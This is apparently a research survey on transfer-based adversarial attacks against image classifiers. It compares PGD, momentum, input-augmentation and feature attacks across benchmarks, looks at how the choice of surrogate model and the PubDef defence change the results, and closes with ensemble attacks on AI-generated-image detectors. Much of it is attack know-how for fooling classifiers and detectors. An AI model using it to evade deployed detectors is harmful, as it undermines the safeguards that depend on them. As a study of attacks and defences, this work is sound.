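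The experiments differ in several other ways.

| | PubDef comparison | 2026 benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | One network per dataset, trained on PGD examples | Seven ordinary networks and five defences |
| Surrogates | 24, half of them robust to attacks or corruption | Usually one ordinary ResNet-50 |
| Plain iterative attack | PGD, with unpublished test settings | I-FGSM from the clean image, with ten steps of 1.6/255 |
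| DI, TI and Admix | Without momentum | With momentum |
| PGN, MEF and OPS | Absent | Included |
| Main scores | Accuracy for each surrogate and attack | Average success rate over all models |

The newer attacks push I-FGSM down the benchmark's ranking, but they aren't the main reason for the conflict, because I-FGSM also ranks last in the benchmark among the methods that both experiments tested. There are six of these if I-FGSM counts as PGD: I-FGSM, momentum PGD, DI, TI, Admix and neuron attribution. I-FGSM's average in the benchmark is more than 11 points below that of momentum PGD.

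Momentum explains some of the difference. In the benchmark, TI beats I-FGSM by about 12 points but beats momentum PGD by less than one, so nearly all of its advantage over I-FGSM could come from the momentum that Wang and colleagues add to it. Without momentum, as in the PubDef comparison, TI might do little better than PGD. DI and Admix beat momentum PGD by 12 and 20 points, so augmentation probably explains much more of their advantage.

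The plain attack's settings may matter almost as much, since larger steps or a shorter run could have helped PGD in the PubDef comparison.

The surrogates could also favour PGD. Augmentation may help less on robust surrogates, or even hurt, as *The Scissors Effect* found for adversarially trained ones. Attacks that use augmentation may therefore rank lower across 24 varied surrogates than on a single ordinary network.

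The effect of the unusual target, PubDef, is harder to assess. Its training on PGD examples should, if anything, have lowered PGD's rank. But the CIFAR-10 results against PubDef were so close that a small change in an attack's strength could move it several places. In the benchmark, by contrast, OPS leads I-FGSM by almost 69 points.

Other papers that rank I-FGSM near the bottom are not all independent evidence, because many use the same code. Guo and colleagues, for instance, tested OPS with TransferAttack, the public collection that Wang and colleagues maintain. Shared code makes attacks easier to compare, but it also leads papers to reuse the same ten small steps and the same default momentum.

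## How much of the newer attacks' lead survives equal settings?

Papers that introduce an attack often compare it with older ones under settings that favor the new attack. For example, the new attack may average 20 gradients per step while the older ones use one, or it alone may use momentum. When two teams reran the best-known attacks on ImageNet under matched settings, the newer attacks lost much of their lead over older augmented attacks, but augmented attacks kept a large lead over plain PGD.

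### The same number of image copies

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared 23 attacks with a PGD baseline in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*. Their evaluation, known as TransferAttackEval, was last updated in 2025. They attacked 5,000 images, mostly with perturbations of up to 16/255, and ran each attack with only its own central technique. DI, TI and Admix therefore ran without momentum, as in the PubDef comparison.

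The team then matched the settings within each family of attacks. For input augmentation, they gave every attack the same number of altered image copies per step. The published versions of DI and TI use one gradient per step, while those of SI, Admix and VT average several. VT is the part of VMI-FGSM that averages gradients over noisy copies.

The number of copies each attack uses can change which one ranks higher. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and a ResNet-50 as the target, VT, the newer attack, succeeded on 68.62% of images with 20 copies. DI succeeded on 65.38% with one copy and 76.46% with 20.

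The table gives success rates for attacks computed on a ResNet-50, with five copies per step for DI, TI, SI, VT and Admix. The columns for ordinary targets average the published results for DenseNet-121, VGG-19, Inception-v3 and ViT.

| Attack | Ordinary targets, 16/255 | Ordinary targets, 8/255 | PubDef, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 54.3% | 36.3% | 48.7% |
| Momentum PGD | 62.8% | 46.0% | 60.8% |
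| Pre-gradient momentum | 69.8% | 52.5% | 73.1% |
| Admix | 62.5% | 48.4% | 63.7% |
| SI | 67.7% | 48.8% | 70.9% |
| TI | 72.6% | 57.8% | 78.4% |
| VT | 72.7% | 52.1% | 79.1% |
| DI | 76.2% | 62.8% | 85.5% |
| Neuron attribution | 83.0% | 62.7% | 89.2% |
| FIA | 86.2% | 63.1% | 92.6% |

DI, the oldest of the five augmentation attacks, beats the other four in every column. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment five times on smaller sets of images, and the success rates of the randomized attacks had standard deviations of at most 1.3 points, so DI's lead isn't due to chance. They also rank TI above the remaining three, but with this surrogate, VT matches TI at the larger budget.

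They explain the order by how much each augmentation varies the image, measured by the change in the logit of the predicted class. The change was 0.23 for DI, only 0.0017 for TI, smaller still for SI and VT, and negative for Admix. This measure fits the order fairly well but not the size of the differences. By this measure, DI's copies are about 135 times as varied as TI's, yet DI's success rate at 16/255 is less than four points higher.

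The matched settings may be unfair to Admix, which was designed to include SI's brightness copies. They reduce it to its central technique, mixing pictures. Even if the comparison tests that technique fairly, it may not show how well the whole attack transfers.

The 2026 benchmark supports the broader point about copies, though. It includes DEM, an early attack that averages gradients over several randomly resized copies of the image, much like DI with more copies. Of the 15 augmentation attacks that Wang and colleagues list after DEM, seven have a lower average success rate, including Admix.

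TransferAttackEval equalises settings within each family of attacks but not between families. DI uses 50 steps with five copies per step, which takes 250 gradients, while FIA and neuron attribution use 50 steps plus 30 gradients to set their weights, or about 80 in total. The feature attacks still beat DI by 7 to 10 points at a perturbation limit of 16/255, but only match it at 8/255.

Halving the budget changes other rankings too. The strongest attacks at 16/255 were generators, networks trained in advance to produce the perturbation in one pass. One generator, CDA, averaged 94.6% on the four ordinary targets at 16/255 but only 41.3% at 8/255, well behind DI.

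### More steps and more visible changes

For each attack, the team plotted success against the number of steps. Momentum PGD, Nesterov momentum and pre-gradient momentum all levelled off within ten steps, and further steps sometimes made them worse. The same decline appeared with ViT and PubDef as targets. Augmentation and feature attacks needed more steps to reach their best results, so the team gave them 50 and kept the momentum attacks at ten.

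A benchmark that stops every attack after ten steps favours momentum, because momentum attacks are near their peak by then while the others are still improving. It is harder to blame short runs for the low rank of plain iterative attacks, because the augmented attacks that beat them in such benchmarks would probably gain more from extra steps than they would.

Attacks with the same limit on pixel changes can also alter the image by different amounts. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues measured this with the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is higher when the altered image is closer to the original. Converted to colour levels, their figures imply a typical change (the root mean square) of about 10.0 levels for PGD, 14.6 for momentum PGD and 10.2 for DI, with a limit of 16.

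Unused budget may partly explain why I-FGSM and PGD transfer badly. PGD leaves much of its budget unused and momentum uses most of that remainder, so some of momentum's gain may come from making larger changes. Larger changes can't explain DI's gain, because its changes are barely larger than PGD's, yet it beats momentum PGD by more than 13 points at 16/255.

Almost all 23 attacks were more visible than PGD on five measures of visibility. One of these, LPIPS, uses a neural network to estimate how different two images look, and a lower score means they look more alike. PGD scored 0.175, DI 0.176, neuron attribution 0.207 and momentum PGD 0.290. If attackers had to keep their changes equally hard to see, momentum PGD would lose some of its advantage over PGD, while DI would lose almost none.

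To check its measurements, the team had ten graduate students compare 3,000 pairs of attacked images, and they rated the generators' images worst in quality. A small network also correctly identified which of the 24 methods had produced an image in 60.43% of cases, compared with about 4% for guessing, so the methods leave recognisably different marks.

### PubDef at a larger budget

The latest version of TransferAttackEval includes PubDef, the defended network against which Sitawarin and colleagues found that PGD performed well. In this test, PGD succeeded on 48.7% of images, and only one of the 23 other attacks did worse. DI succeeded on 85.5% and neuron attribution on 89.2%, although Sitawarin and colleagues had found neuron attribution the weakest of their 11 attacks on ImageNet.

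Both studies attacked PubDef on ImageNet, so neither the defence nor the dataset alone can explain why their results conflict. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues note that the original tests used a budget of 4/255, a figure missing from the PubDef paper and a quarter of their own budget. This difference is a plausible explanation, since PubDef may resist small changes of the kind it was trained on but not much larger ones.

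The two evaluations also differed in other settings. TransferAttackEval used one ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate, while the PubDef team used 24 varied networks. TransferAttackEval also ran the augmentation attacks with five copies for 50 steps. For neuron attribution, it chose the middle layer after testing several, whereas the PubDef team used an early layer without tuning that choice.

With five copies per step, TI without momentum beat PGD by 18 points on ordinary targets at 16/255, and by almost 30 on PubDef. These results also contradict the guess, drawn from the 2026 benchmark, that it might do little better than PGD.

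### What still helps once other parts are in place

Several augmentations may each help alone but have the same effect. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) tested this by combining them. Its benchmark, TA-Bench, covers more than 30 methods and uses the same ten networks as surrogates and targets: five convolutional networks, four transformers and MLP-Mixer.

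The evaluation used 5,000 ImageNet images that all the targets classify correctly, a perturbation budget of 8/255, and 100 steps of 1/255 for each attack. It tested each surrogate's attacks on the other nine networks, and the main score is the targets' remaining accuracy, averaged over all ten surrogates. It also resized and cropped the attacked images as each target's own software would. Many earlier tests skipped this step, which makes attacks look slightly stronger. With a ResNet-50 surrogate, including the step raised the targets' accuracy under I-FGSM from 86.16% to 87.79%.

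The team searched through combinations of augmentations and momentum. The strongest stack does five things:

1. It adds uniform random noise to the image.
2. It drops random patches of the perturbation.
3. It resizes and pads the image, as in DI.
4. It shifts the image, a version of TI that worked better than blurring the gradient.
5. It uses pre-gradient momentum.

The stack applies all of these changes to a single copy, so it computes one gradient per step, just like I-FGSM. The team then replaced I-FGSM with the stack and tested whether more complicated methods still improved the result. The table shows the targets' remaining accuracy, so lower numbers mean stronger attacks.

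| Method added | With I-FGSM | With the stack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.58% | 42.42% |
| TAP, an early feature attack | 91.25% | 51.54% |
| FIA | 80.07% | 54.14% |
| ILA++, a middle-layer attack | 79.85% | 41.50% |
| Neuron attribution | 72.65% | 42.60% |

Adding neuron attribution to I-FGSM lowers accuracy by 19 points, the best result among the loss and gradient methods that the team could run on every surrogate. Adding it to the stack has no effect on average, and adding FIA makes the attack almost 12 points weaker. Someone who tested the two methods only with I-FGSM would conclude that both are valuable additions.

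Neuron attribution's gains and losses with different surrogates cancel out in the average. Adding it to the stack lowered accuracy by 4.0 points with Inception-v3 as the surrogate and by 5.3 with MLP-Mixer, but raised it by 2.3 with a ResNet-50. The method's inventors developed and tested it on four networks, including Inception-v3. An attacker who could predict which surrogates it helps with could still gain from using it.

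Adding brightness copies (SI) or mixing (Admix) didn't help either. Adding SI to the stack raised the targets' accuracy to 43.12%, and adding Admix raised it to 44.11%. Li and colleagues suspect that the combined changes distort the image so much that it no longer resembles the surrogate's training images. They used default settings for each augmentation and only one copy per step, so tuning the settings and using more copies might still help.

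The type of momentum hardly mattered either. With the same four augmentations, accuracy was 42.42% for pre-gradient momentum, 42.45% for Nesterov momentum and 42.46% for ordinary momentum. In TransferAttackEval, where these attacks ran without augmentation, pre-gradient momentum beat ordinary momentum by seven points at 16/255. Augmentation seems to remove whatever problem the look-ahead step in pre-gradient and Nesterov momentum was solving. All three versions use momentum, so the comparison doesn't show that momentum itself is useless.

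The random start also matters little. In most of the combinations the team tested, PGD did slightly worse than I-FGSM. PGD's random start, which the I-FGSM in other benchmarks lacks, is therefore unlikely to explain why PGD ranked well in the PubDef comparison.

Plain PGD still transfers worse than augmented PGD. I-FGSM and the stack both take 100 steps with one gradient each, but I-FGSM fools 8.4% of targets and the stack fools 57.6%. A shorter run might have helped I-FGSM, whose transfer often falls as steps are added, but probably not by 49 points. TA-Bench shows that many parts can replace one another, but an attack still needs some of them to transfer well.

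Some methods still helped. The skip gradient method (SGM) sends more of the gradient through a network's skip connections, which carry a signal past a group of layers. Adding it to the stack lowered accuracy from 35.70% to 31.97% with a ResNet-50 surrogate and from 52.98% to 27.82% with EfficientNetV2-M. MoreBayesian, which fine-tunes the surrogate so that the attacker can sample many versions of it, lowered the ResNet-50 figure to 27.09%. These gains hold at the same number of steps, but fine-tuning takes extra computation. MoreBayesian and ILA++ are also the team's own methods.

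The choice of base also matters in comparisons with generators. With a ResNet-152 surrogate, the stack reduced the targets' accuracy to 31.14%, while GAPF, the best generator Li and colleagues tested, reduced it to 52.91%. In TransferAttackEval, four of the five generators beat every augmentation attack at 16/255, averaged over the ordinary targets, but none of the augmentation attacks ran as a full stack with momentum.

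### Baselines with the same number of gradients

Li and colleagues also ran a stricter test on three attacks that average several gradients per step. VT adds random noise and computes 20 gradients at each step. IR drops patches of the perturbation and penalises interactions between its parts. TAIG uses integrated gradients, which, like neuron attribution, follow a path from a blank image.

VT, IR and TAIG each come with a theory of why they transfer, but all three also average gradients over altered copies of the image. For each attack, the team built a plain baseline that only averages gradients over such copies. The baseline for VT uses noisy copies, the one for IR uses copies with patches dropped, and the one for TAIG uses dimmed copies with added noise. Each attack and its baseline computed the same number of gradients at every step.

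On average across surrogates, all three baselines reduced the targets' accuracy more than the attacks they imitated did. The baselines' averaging therefore accounts for the gains that the papers attributed to something else. This is unsurprising for VT, whose formula reduces to an ordinary average over nearby points.

This is good evidence against three particular explanations, but the compute comparison applies only to the setting tested. The baseline computes 20 gradients per step, while I-FGSM computes one. The result therefore suggests using extra gradients on simple augmented copies of the image before trying anything complicated, rather than going back to one unaugmented gradient.

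### Targeted attacks and a plain loss

Targeted attacks, which try to make another network return a chosen wrong label, show more clearly how settings can make a simple method perform badly. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) argued in *On Success and Simplicity* that earlier tests had stopped simple attacks after too few iterations. Researchers had long believed that targeted transfer required computationally intensive methods, such as training a generator for every label.

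Their logit attack maximises the chosen label's logit, zₜ, and ignores the other classes. The usual alternative minimises the cross-entropy for that label, and the two losses respond differently to zₜ:

cross-entropy: ∂L/∂zₜ = pₜ − 1

logit loss: ∂L/∂zₜ = −1

Here pₜ is the surrogate's probability for the chosen label. Once pₜ reaches 0.99, the cross-entropy derivative has shrunk to −0.01, so the loss does little to drive the attack further, even if other networks don't yet predict that label. The derivative of the logit loss stays constant as pₜ rises.

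Shrinking gradients may not be the whole explanation, because the paper's momentum formula divides every gradient by its own size, which would undo the shrinking unless the gradient rounded to zero. The gradients of the losses also point in different directions, since cross-entropy lowers the logits of competing classes as well as raising that of the chosen class.

The table shows targeted success rates for attacks crafted on a ResNet-50 and tested on a DenseNet-121, with a perturbation limit of 16/255. Po+Trip is an earlier, more elaborate loss meant to solve the same problem.

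| Loss | 20 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 26.9% | 39.4% | 42.6% |
| Po+Trip | 26.7% | 53.0% | 54.7% |
| Logit | 29.3% | 63.3% | 72.5% |

The losses look almost equal after 20 steps, but the logit loss leads by at least 18 points after 300. A rerun in *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) reached 71.8% for the logit loss at 300 steps, so the result is repeatable with the same code. In another test, which attacked several similar networks at once, Po+Trip beat cross-entropy 56.8% to 51.6% after 20 steps but trailed it 84.4% to 87.7% after 100.

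The logit attack was also competitive with TTP, which trains a generator for each target label. With one ResNet-50 available, TTP had the higher success rate on DenseNet-121 at a perturbation budget of 16/255 (79.6% vs. 75.9%), but the logit attack did better at 8/255 (44.5% vs. 37.5%). With four ResNets, the logit attack did better at both budgets.

Even the simple attacks in the table used momentum, TI and DI, so they weren't plain PGD. Zhao, Liu and Larson found that DI alone produced substantial targeted transfer, while momentum or TI alone made little difference. The later TransferAttackEval results are consistent with this. Targeted versions of momentum PGD and Nesterov momentum stayed below 3% success however long they ran, and pre-gradient momentum averaged 9.4%.

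By 2026 the logit attack no longer ranked near the top. Wang and colleagues ran each targeted attack for 300 steps on a ResNet-50 surrogate and tested it on 12 other models. The logit attack had an average success rate of 11.2%. CFM, which mixes features from clean images into the surrogate's computation, averaged 32.4%, and L2T, an augmentation attack that learns which transformations to combine, averaged 53.0%.

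The logit attack's low score may be unreliable, because the attack fooled even the surrogate on only 57.2% of images. It succeeded on 22.8% of images against VGG-16, compared with 62.7% in the original paper. The benchmark adds only momentum to most attacks with a new loss, so the logit attack may have run without DI, but that wouldn't obviously explain why it failed so often on the surrogate. Even its original result on VGG-16 is below L2T's 80.5%, so L2T is probably stronger.

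*Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022) introduced SU, which adds to the logit attack by attacking the whole image and a random crop together. The paper reports that SU needs two forward passes per step, compared with at least five for SI, Admix and EMI, and that it improved every attack it was added to. In the 2026 benchmark, however, SU's average success rate excluding the surrogate was only 3.4%, less than a third of the logit attack's.

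### Whether the newest attacks would keep their lead

Neither re-evaluation of untargeted attacks tested current leaders such as MEF and OPS. TransferAttackEval's 2025 version covers attacks published between 2018 and 2023, and TA-Bench includes none published after 2023. Their findings about VT, Admix and neuron attribution therefore don't rule out that the best attacks have improved since.

The 2026 benchmark can't show how much of the newer attacks' lead would survive equal computation, because it equalises the number of steps but not the number of gradients. With default settings, OPS computes 26 gradients per step, while DI computes one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that many recent attacks owe their success to extra computation, and they recommend that future papers report how much they use. *Season* (2026), an attack paper published in August, still runs its baselines for ten steps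 under shared benchmark settings, although those baselines range from momentum PGD to Admix, which computes several gradients per step.

The closest thing to an equal-compute test of a recent attack comes from Qiu and colleagues, who found that MEF beat PGN by 8% with the same amount of computation. This is evidence of progress among attacks that search for flat regions, but it doesn't show that MEF would beat a well-chosen stack of simple augmentations with as many gradients. They also prove that RAP, an older flatness attack, is a special case of MEF's objective with a single sampled point, so some of the difference between older and newer attacks may again come from using more samples.

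By a rough estimate, OPS would still lead at equal settings. Raising DI from one copy to 20 added 11 points in TransferAttackEval's test of transfer from Inception-v3 to a ResNet-50. In the 2026 benchmark, OPS leads DI by more than 40 points and leads DEM, which already averages over several resized copies, by 23. The gain from extra copies depends on the networks and the number of steps, but it would have to be several times larger than 11 points for DI to catch up with OPS.

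OPS is built largely from random noise, resizing and padding, averaged gradients and momentum, which still helped in these comparisons. If it leads when every attack computes the same number of gradients, as seems likely, that would support choosing and combining simple augmentations well. An experiment could confirm this lead by giving OPS, MEF, DI with many copies and TA-Bench's stack the same total number of gradients, letting each use its best number of steps, and repeating the test at 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255. No such comparison appears to have been published.

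## How much depends on the surrogate model?

Switching to an adversarially trained surrogate can bring most of the gain of a better algorithm, and the better algorithm then adds little. In TA-Bench, Li and colleagues found that plain I-FGSM from an ordinary ResNet-50 left the targets with 87.79% accuracy, while their combination of four augmentations and momentum left them with 35.70%. From an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the same two attacks left 47.49% and 43.00%, so the gap between them shrank from 52 points to less than five.

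Differences in the surrogates could help reconcile the rankings. Half of the surrogates in the PubDef comparison were robust to attacks or corruption, whereas the 2026 benchmark that put I-FGSM last used one ordinary ResNet-50.

### A better surrogate or a better algorithm

Li and colleagues tested four altered versions of ResNet-50, each from an earlier paper on building better surrogates:

- RFA uses adversarial training.
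- DRA fine-tunes a network so that attacks on it push pictures away from the distribution of clean ones.
- LGV fine-tunes a network at a high learning rate and collects the versions it passes through.
- MoreBayesian samples many versions of a fine-tuned network.

The table gives the targets' remaining accuracy at a budget of 8/255. The last two columns cover 15 other networks that Li and colleagues did not use for tuning.

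| ResNet-50 surrogate | I-FGSM | Stack | I-FGSM, further targets | Stack, further targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.79% | 35.70% | 89.95% | 52.38% |
| LGV | 74.84% | 31.82% | 78.37% | 50.79% |
| MoreBayesian | 63.40% | 27.09% | 68.18% | 47.13% |
| DRA | 48.55% | 51.10% | 65.76% | 68.80% |
| RFA | 47.49% | 43.00% | 63.93% | 62.08% |

Keeping I-FGSM but switching the surrogate to RFA lowers accuracy on the first set of targets by 40 points, about three quarters of the drop the stack achieves with the ordinary network as the surrogate. When DRA is the surrogate, adding the stack makes the attack slightly weaker on both sets of targets.

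But a good surrogate doesn't make elaborate algorithms unnecessary at this budget. Plain I-FGSM from RFA still does 12 points worse than the stack from an ordinary ResNet-50. The strongest attacks in the table combine the stack with LGV or MoreBayesian. The stack gains 43 and 36 points from those two surrogates on the first set of targets. Among the improved surrogates, the algorithm made little difference only with RFA and DRA.

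The simple attack compares better at 16/255, the budget most benchmarks use. I-FGSM left 15.18% accuracy with RFA as the surrogate and 13.43% with DRA, while the stack left 15.30% with the ordinary ResNet-50. Adding the stack to RFA still lowered accuracy to 9.67%, about a third less than with I-FGSM alone.

The stack may also be a poor match for RFA. Li and colleagues chose its parts by testing combinations on ten ordinary networks, and one part is random resizing, which *The Scissors Effect* found especially harmful on adversarially trained surrogates. A combination chosen for RFA might gain more than 4.5 points. The gain also depends on the target. Against three adversarially trained networks, the stack helped RFA more (91.83% to 86.37%) than it helped the ordinary ResNet-50 (95.57% to 94.17%).

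### Why a robust surrogate gives useful gradients

How far an attack raises the target's loss depends on how well the two networks' gradients agree. Let g be the gradient of the target's loss at a picture and ĝ the gradient of the surrogate's. If the budget limits the overall size of the change to ε, the best single step on the surrogate is ε · ĝ / ‖ĝ‖₂. For a small ε, that step raises the target's loss by about

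ε · ‖g‖₂ · cos θ, where cos θ = (ĝ · g) / (‖ĝ‖₂ · ‖g‖₂)

Here θ is the angle between the two gradients. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2019) uses cos θ as a measure of gradient alignment. When cos θ is 1, the surrogate is as useful as the target, and when it is 0, the step does nothing. The attacker can't change ‖g‖₂, the length of the target's gradient, but can change the direction of the step by choosing another surrogate or by using an algorithm that replaces ĝ with a vector better aligned with g.

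PGD steps along signs, so for PGD the question is how often the signs agree. Count each pixel value in proportion to the size of the target's gradient there, and let q be the share on which the surrogate has the right sign. A full-size sign step then raises the target's loss by about

ε · ‖g‖₁ · (2q − 1)

If q is 50%, the step is no more effective than random noise. If q is 55%, the step has a tenth of the effect it would have if the attacker had the target's weights. That can be enough, because the effect adds up over thousands of pixel values.

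Adversarial training affects these quantities through the loss it minimises, which is the highest loss anywhere within the budget. For a small budget, that is roughly

J(x) + ε · ‖∇J(x)‖₁

The second term penalises large gradients. A network could keep this penalty low with a surface that is flat at the clean picture but jagged nearby. Training with a multi-step attack such as PGD tends to flatten the surroundings too, because the attack also searches there. On a smoother surface, the gradient changes less from step to step, so the steps of I-FGSM point in similar directions more often, and momentum and averaging have less noise to remove. This would explain why the stack adds so little to RFA.

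Smoothness alone wouldn't make two networks agree. The usual explanation for agreement is that they rely on some of the same features. An ordinary network can rely on faint patterns that happen to predict the label, and these may differ between networks. A robust network has to use features that survive small changes, such as larger shapes. Ordinary networks use those features too, so an attack that damages them should fool many kinds of network, while an attack on one network's faint patterns may fool only that network. In an early hint of this, Goodfellow and colleagues' examples transferred about twice as well from an adversarially trained network to an ordinary one as in the other direction.

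The argument also implies that a surrogate can be too robust. If it doesn't use most of the features that an ordinary target uses, its gradients will miss many of the target's weaknesses. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021), the paper behind RFA, therefore recommends surrogates that are only slightly robust.

### What the PubDef surrogates add

Sitawarin and colleagues measured agreement directly, using finished perturbations rather than gradients. They computed the cosine similarity between every pair of their CIFAR-10 attacks and averaged it within and between the four groups of surrogates. The average was 0.23 within the group trained on ℓ∞ attacks, 0.24 within the ℓ2 group, and only 0.04 within the ordinary group. By comparison, the similarity of two random perturbations of a CIFAR-10 picture averages zero and typically differs from it by about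 0.02.

Sitawarin and colleagues point out that the ordinary group has 12 surrogates and the others have four, so its attacks should be more varied anyway. With 11 algorithms per surrogate, about 23% of the pairs of attacks in a group of four surrogates come from the same surrogate, compared with 8% in a group of 12. By a rough calculation, this difference could make attacks in the smaller groups look about three times as similar if attacks from different surrogates had nothing in common. The measured ratio is nearly six, and the similarity between the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 groups, where no pair shares a surrogate, was still 0.17. Attacks from different adversarially trained surrogates therefore do seem to resemble one another.

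A second analysis supports this, although it covers only three images. For each image, the team looked for the main directions along which the perturbations varied. In the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 groups, about 15 directions accounted for 90% of the variation among up to 44 attacks.

The surrogates trained on ℓ∞ attacks also produced stronger attacks on PubDef than the other groups did, by a large margin on CIFAR-100 and a smaller one on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. If elaborate algorithms gain little from robust surrogates, PGD should come closest to the strongest attack where those surrogates have the largest advantage, and it did. On CIFAR-100, PGD did 93% as much damage as the strongest attack. On ImageNet, where the strongest attack used an ordinary ResNet-50, PGD did 64% as much. Three datasets are too few to establish a pattern, and they differ in other ways. Ranking the algorithms separately on robust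 and ordinary surrogates would be a better test, but Sitawarin and colleagues don't report those rankings.

The choice of surrogate could matter far more than the choice of algorithm if the defender had overlooked a whole group of surrogate models. The team tested this by retraining PubDef on CIFAR-10 without one of its four surrogates.

| Group missing from PubDef's training | Accuracy under the strongest attack |
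|---|---|
| None | 88.6% |
| Ordinary | 83.4% |
| Trained on ℓ∞ attacks | 80.6% |
| Trained on ℓ2 attacks | 60.1% |
| Trained to resist corruption | 56.9% |

In each case, the strongest attack came from the missing group. An attacker with a kind of surrogate that the defender hadn't prepared for could therefore gain up to 32 points. Against the full PubDef on the same dataset, switching from PGD to the best of 11 algorithms gained at most 1.7 points. Removing a surrogate also leaves fewer in training, so the team repeated the test with a replacement from another group. They reached the same conclusion, although the drop for the corruption group was smaller.

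The groups don't protect against one another equally. PubDef had more than 80% accuracy against attacks from ordinary networks when trained on a single corruption-resistant surrogate, and against attacks from the ℓ∞ group when trained on a single ℓ2 surrogate. Training on an ℓ∞ surrogate, however, gave little protection against the ℓ2 group. So no surrogate is best in general, even among robust ones, because a surrogate's usefulness depends partly on what the target was trained on.

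### Rankings that reverse

Ordinary surrogates can also change how the attacks rank. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (Yu, Gu and colleagues, 2023) tested 12 attacks, using up to seven surrogates, on 18 ImageNet networks. Besides convolutional networks and transformers, the targets included spiking networks, whose units send discrete pulses, and dynamic networks, which process a shrunken image first and add detail only if confidence in the first prediction is low. PGD took 40 steps of 2/255 within a budget of 16/255.

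The table shows how many of the 18 networks an attacked picture fooled on average. The count includes the surrogate, which these attacks almost always fool.

| Surrogate | PGD | TI | DI | Momentum PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 2.42 | 3.60 | 3.73 | 4.04 |
| Swin-B | 2.66 | 3.99 | 5.45 | 4.55 |
| ResNet-50 | 4.22 | 4.81 | 7.01 | 6.51 |
| ViT-B | 5.11 | 4.54 | 9.40 | 7.65 |
| DenseNet-121 | 5.19 | 5.27 | 7.82 | 7.50 |
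| DeiT-B | 5.31 | 4.43 | 9.49 | 8.12 |
| VGG-16 | 5.49 | 5.73 | 6.59 | 6.91 |

TI transfers better than PGD from five of the seven surrogates, but worse from ViT-B and DeiT-B. Momentum PGD transfers better than DI from Inception-v3 and VGG-16, but worse from the other five. Plain PGD run on VGG-16 also fools more networks than DI run on Inception-v3, so a poor choice of surrogate can outweigh the benefit of a better algorithm.

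However, DI and momentum PGD beat plain PGD from all seven surrogates, and Yu and colleagues found PGD the weakest attack in most of their tests. All seven surrogates are ordinary networks, so if the surrogate explains PGD's good rank against PubDef, the explanation must involve robust surrogates and not just a wider choice of architectures.

The order of attacks also changes with the target, even when the surrogate stays the same. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, LinBP, which skips the network's nonlinear layers when it computes the gradient, fooled VGG-16 on 91.50% of pictures, compared with 85.40% for the skip gradient method (SGM). Against ViT-B, SGM led by 13.40% to 9.50%. IR beat momentum PGD against VGG-16 (66.34% to 61.96%) but lost to it against a spiking version of the same network (60.28% to 68.60%). Papers that test different kinds of target can therefore rank the same attacks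 differently.

In TA-Bench, the choice among ordinary surrogates mattered more when the attack was stronger. Plain I-FGSM left the 15 further targets with 89.5% to 96.4% accuracy, depending on which of the ten ordinary surrogates it used. With the stack, accuracy ranged from 42.1% (ViT-B surrogate) to 69.7% (Inception-v3 surrogate). A study that compares surrogates using only plain I-FGSM may therefore miss these differences and conclude that the architecture hardly matters.

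The surrogate's training can matter as well as its architecture. ViT-B and DeiT-B share a design but differ in training. Li and colleagues added self-ensemble, a method that attacks the predictions a transformer could make from each of its blocks, to the stack on both. Against the 15 targets, it strengthened the attack from DeiT-B, lowering accuracy from 48.85% to 36.42%, but weakened the attack from ViT-B, raising accuracy from 42.13% to 49.70%.

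### Attacking several surrogates at once

An attacker who doesn't know which surrogate suits the target can attack several together. The simplest way is to run PGD on their average loss:

(1/M) · Σ Jₘ(x), for surrogates m = 1 to M

Attacking several surrogates jointly helped in one study but did not in another. In the 2026 benchmark, a joint attack on four networks had nearly double the success rate of momentum PGD using only a ResNet-50. Sitawarin and colleagues built three sets of four surrogates, one from each group, averaged the logits within each set and ran all 11 algorithms on each set. The best of these 33 joint attacks left PubDef with 91.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the best single-surrogate attack lowered it to 88.6%.

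The two results use different baselines. The benchmark compares a joint attack against an attack on one fixed surrogate, while the PubDef team compares it against attacks on the best of 24 surrogates. The PubDef team also tried far more single-surrogate attacks than joint ones, which gave the single surrogates more chances to produce the strongest attack. In addition, each joint attack drew on the same four groups that PubDef had trained on.

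In *RAID*, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) made both comparisons on the same data for a different kind of classifier, detectors of AI-generated images. They ran PGD on each of seven detectors alone and then on six at a time, keeping the seventh as the target. They measured success by how far the attack reduced the detector's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random generated image above a random real one. A complete reversal of the detector's ranking counts as 100%.

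Averaging their published results at 16/255 over the seven targets gives the following:

| Surrogates used | Average success |
|---|---|
| One detector, picked at random | 35.2% |
| The other six detectors together | 81.7% |
| The best single detector for each target | 89.3% |

The joint attack, which uses six detectors as surrogates, does far better than an attack on one surrogate chosen at random and somewhat worse than an attack on the best one. For six of the seven targets, attacking a single detector, usually one from the same family as the target, worked better than attacking all six together. For example, attacks on CLIP-based detectors scored at least 77.6% against other CLIP-based detectors and at most 5.5% against two convolutional ones. A joint attack is therefore most useful when the attacker can't tell which family the target belongs to.

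Once an attacker has several surrogates, the choice of algorithm seems to matter less. Eddoubi and colleagues compared joint PGD with AutoPGD and CWA, an attack designed to find weaknesses that all the surrogates share.

| Budget | PGD | AutoPGD | CWA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 70.6% | 72.0% | 85.7% |
| 16/255 | 81.7% | 83.2% | 89.6% |
| 32/255 | 88.7% | 89.9% | 89.5% |

AutoPGD gained only 1.2 to 1.5 points. CWA gained 15 points at the smallest budget and 8 at the middle one. At the largest budget, 32/255, the three attacks scored nearly the same, and PGD beat CWA on three of the seven detectors. There may be less room for improvement at that budget, since PGD was already close to 90%.

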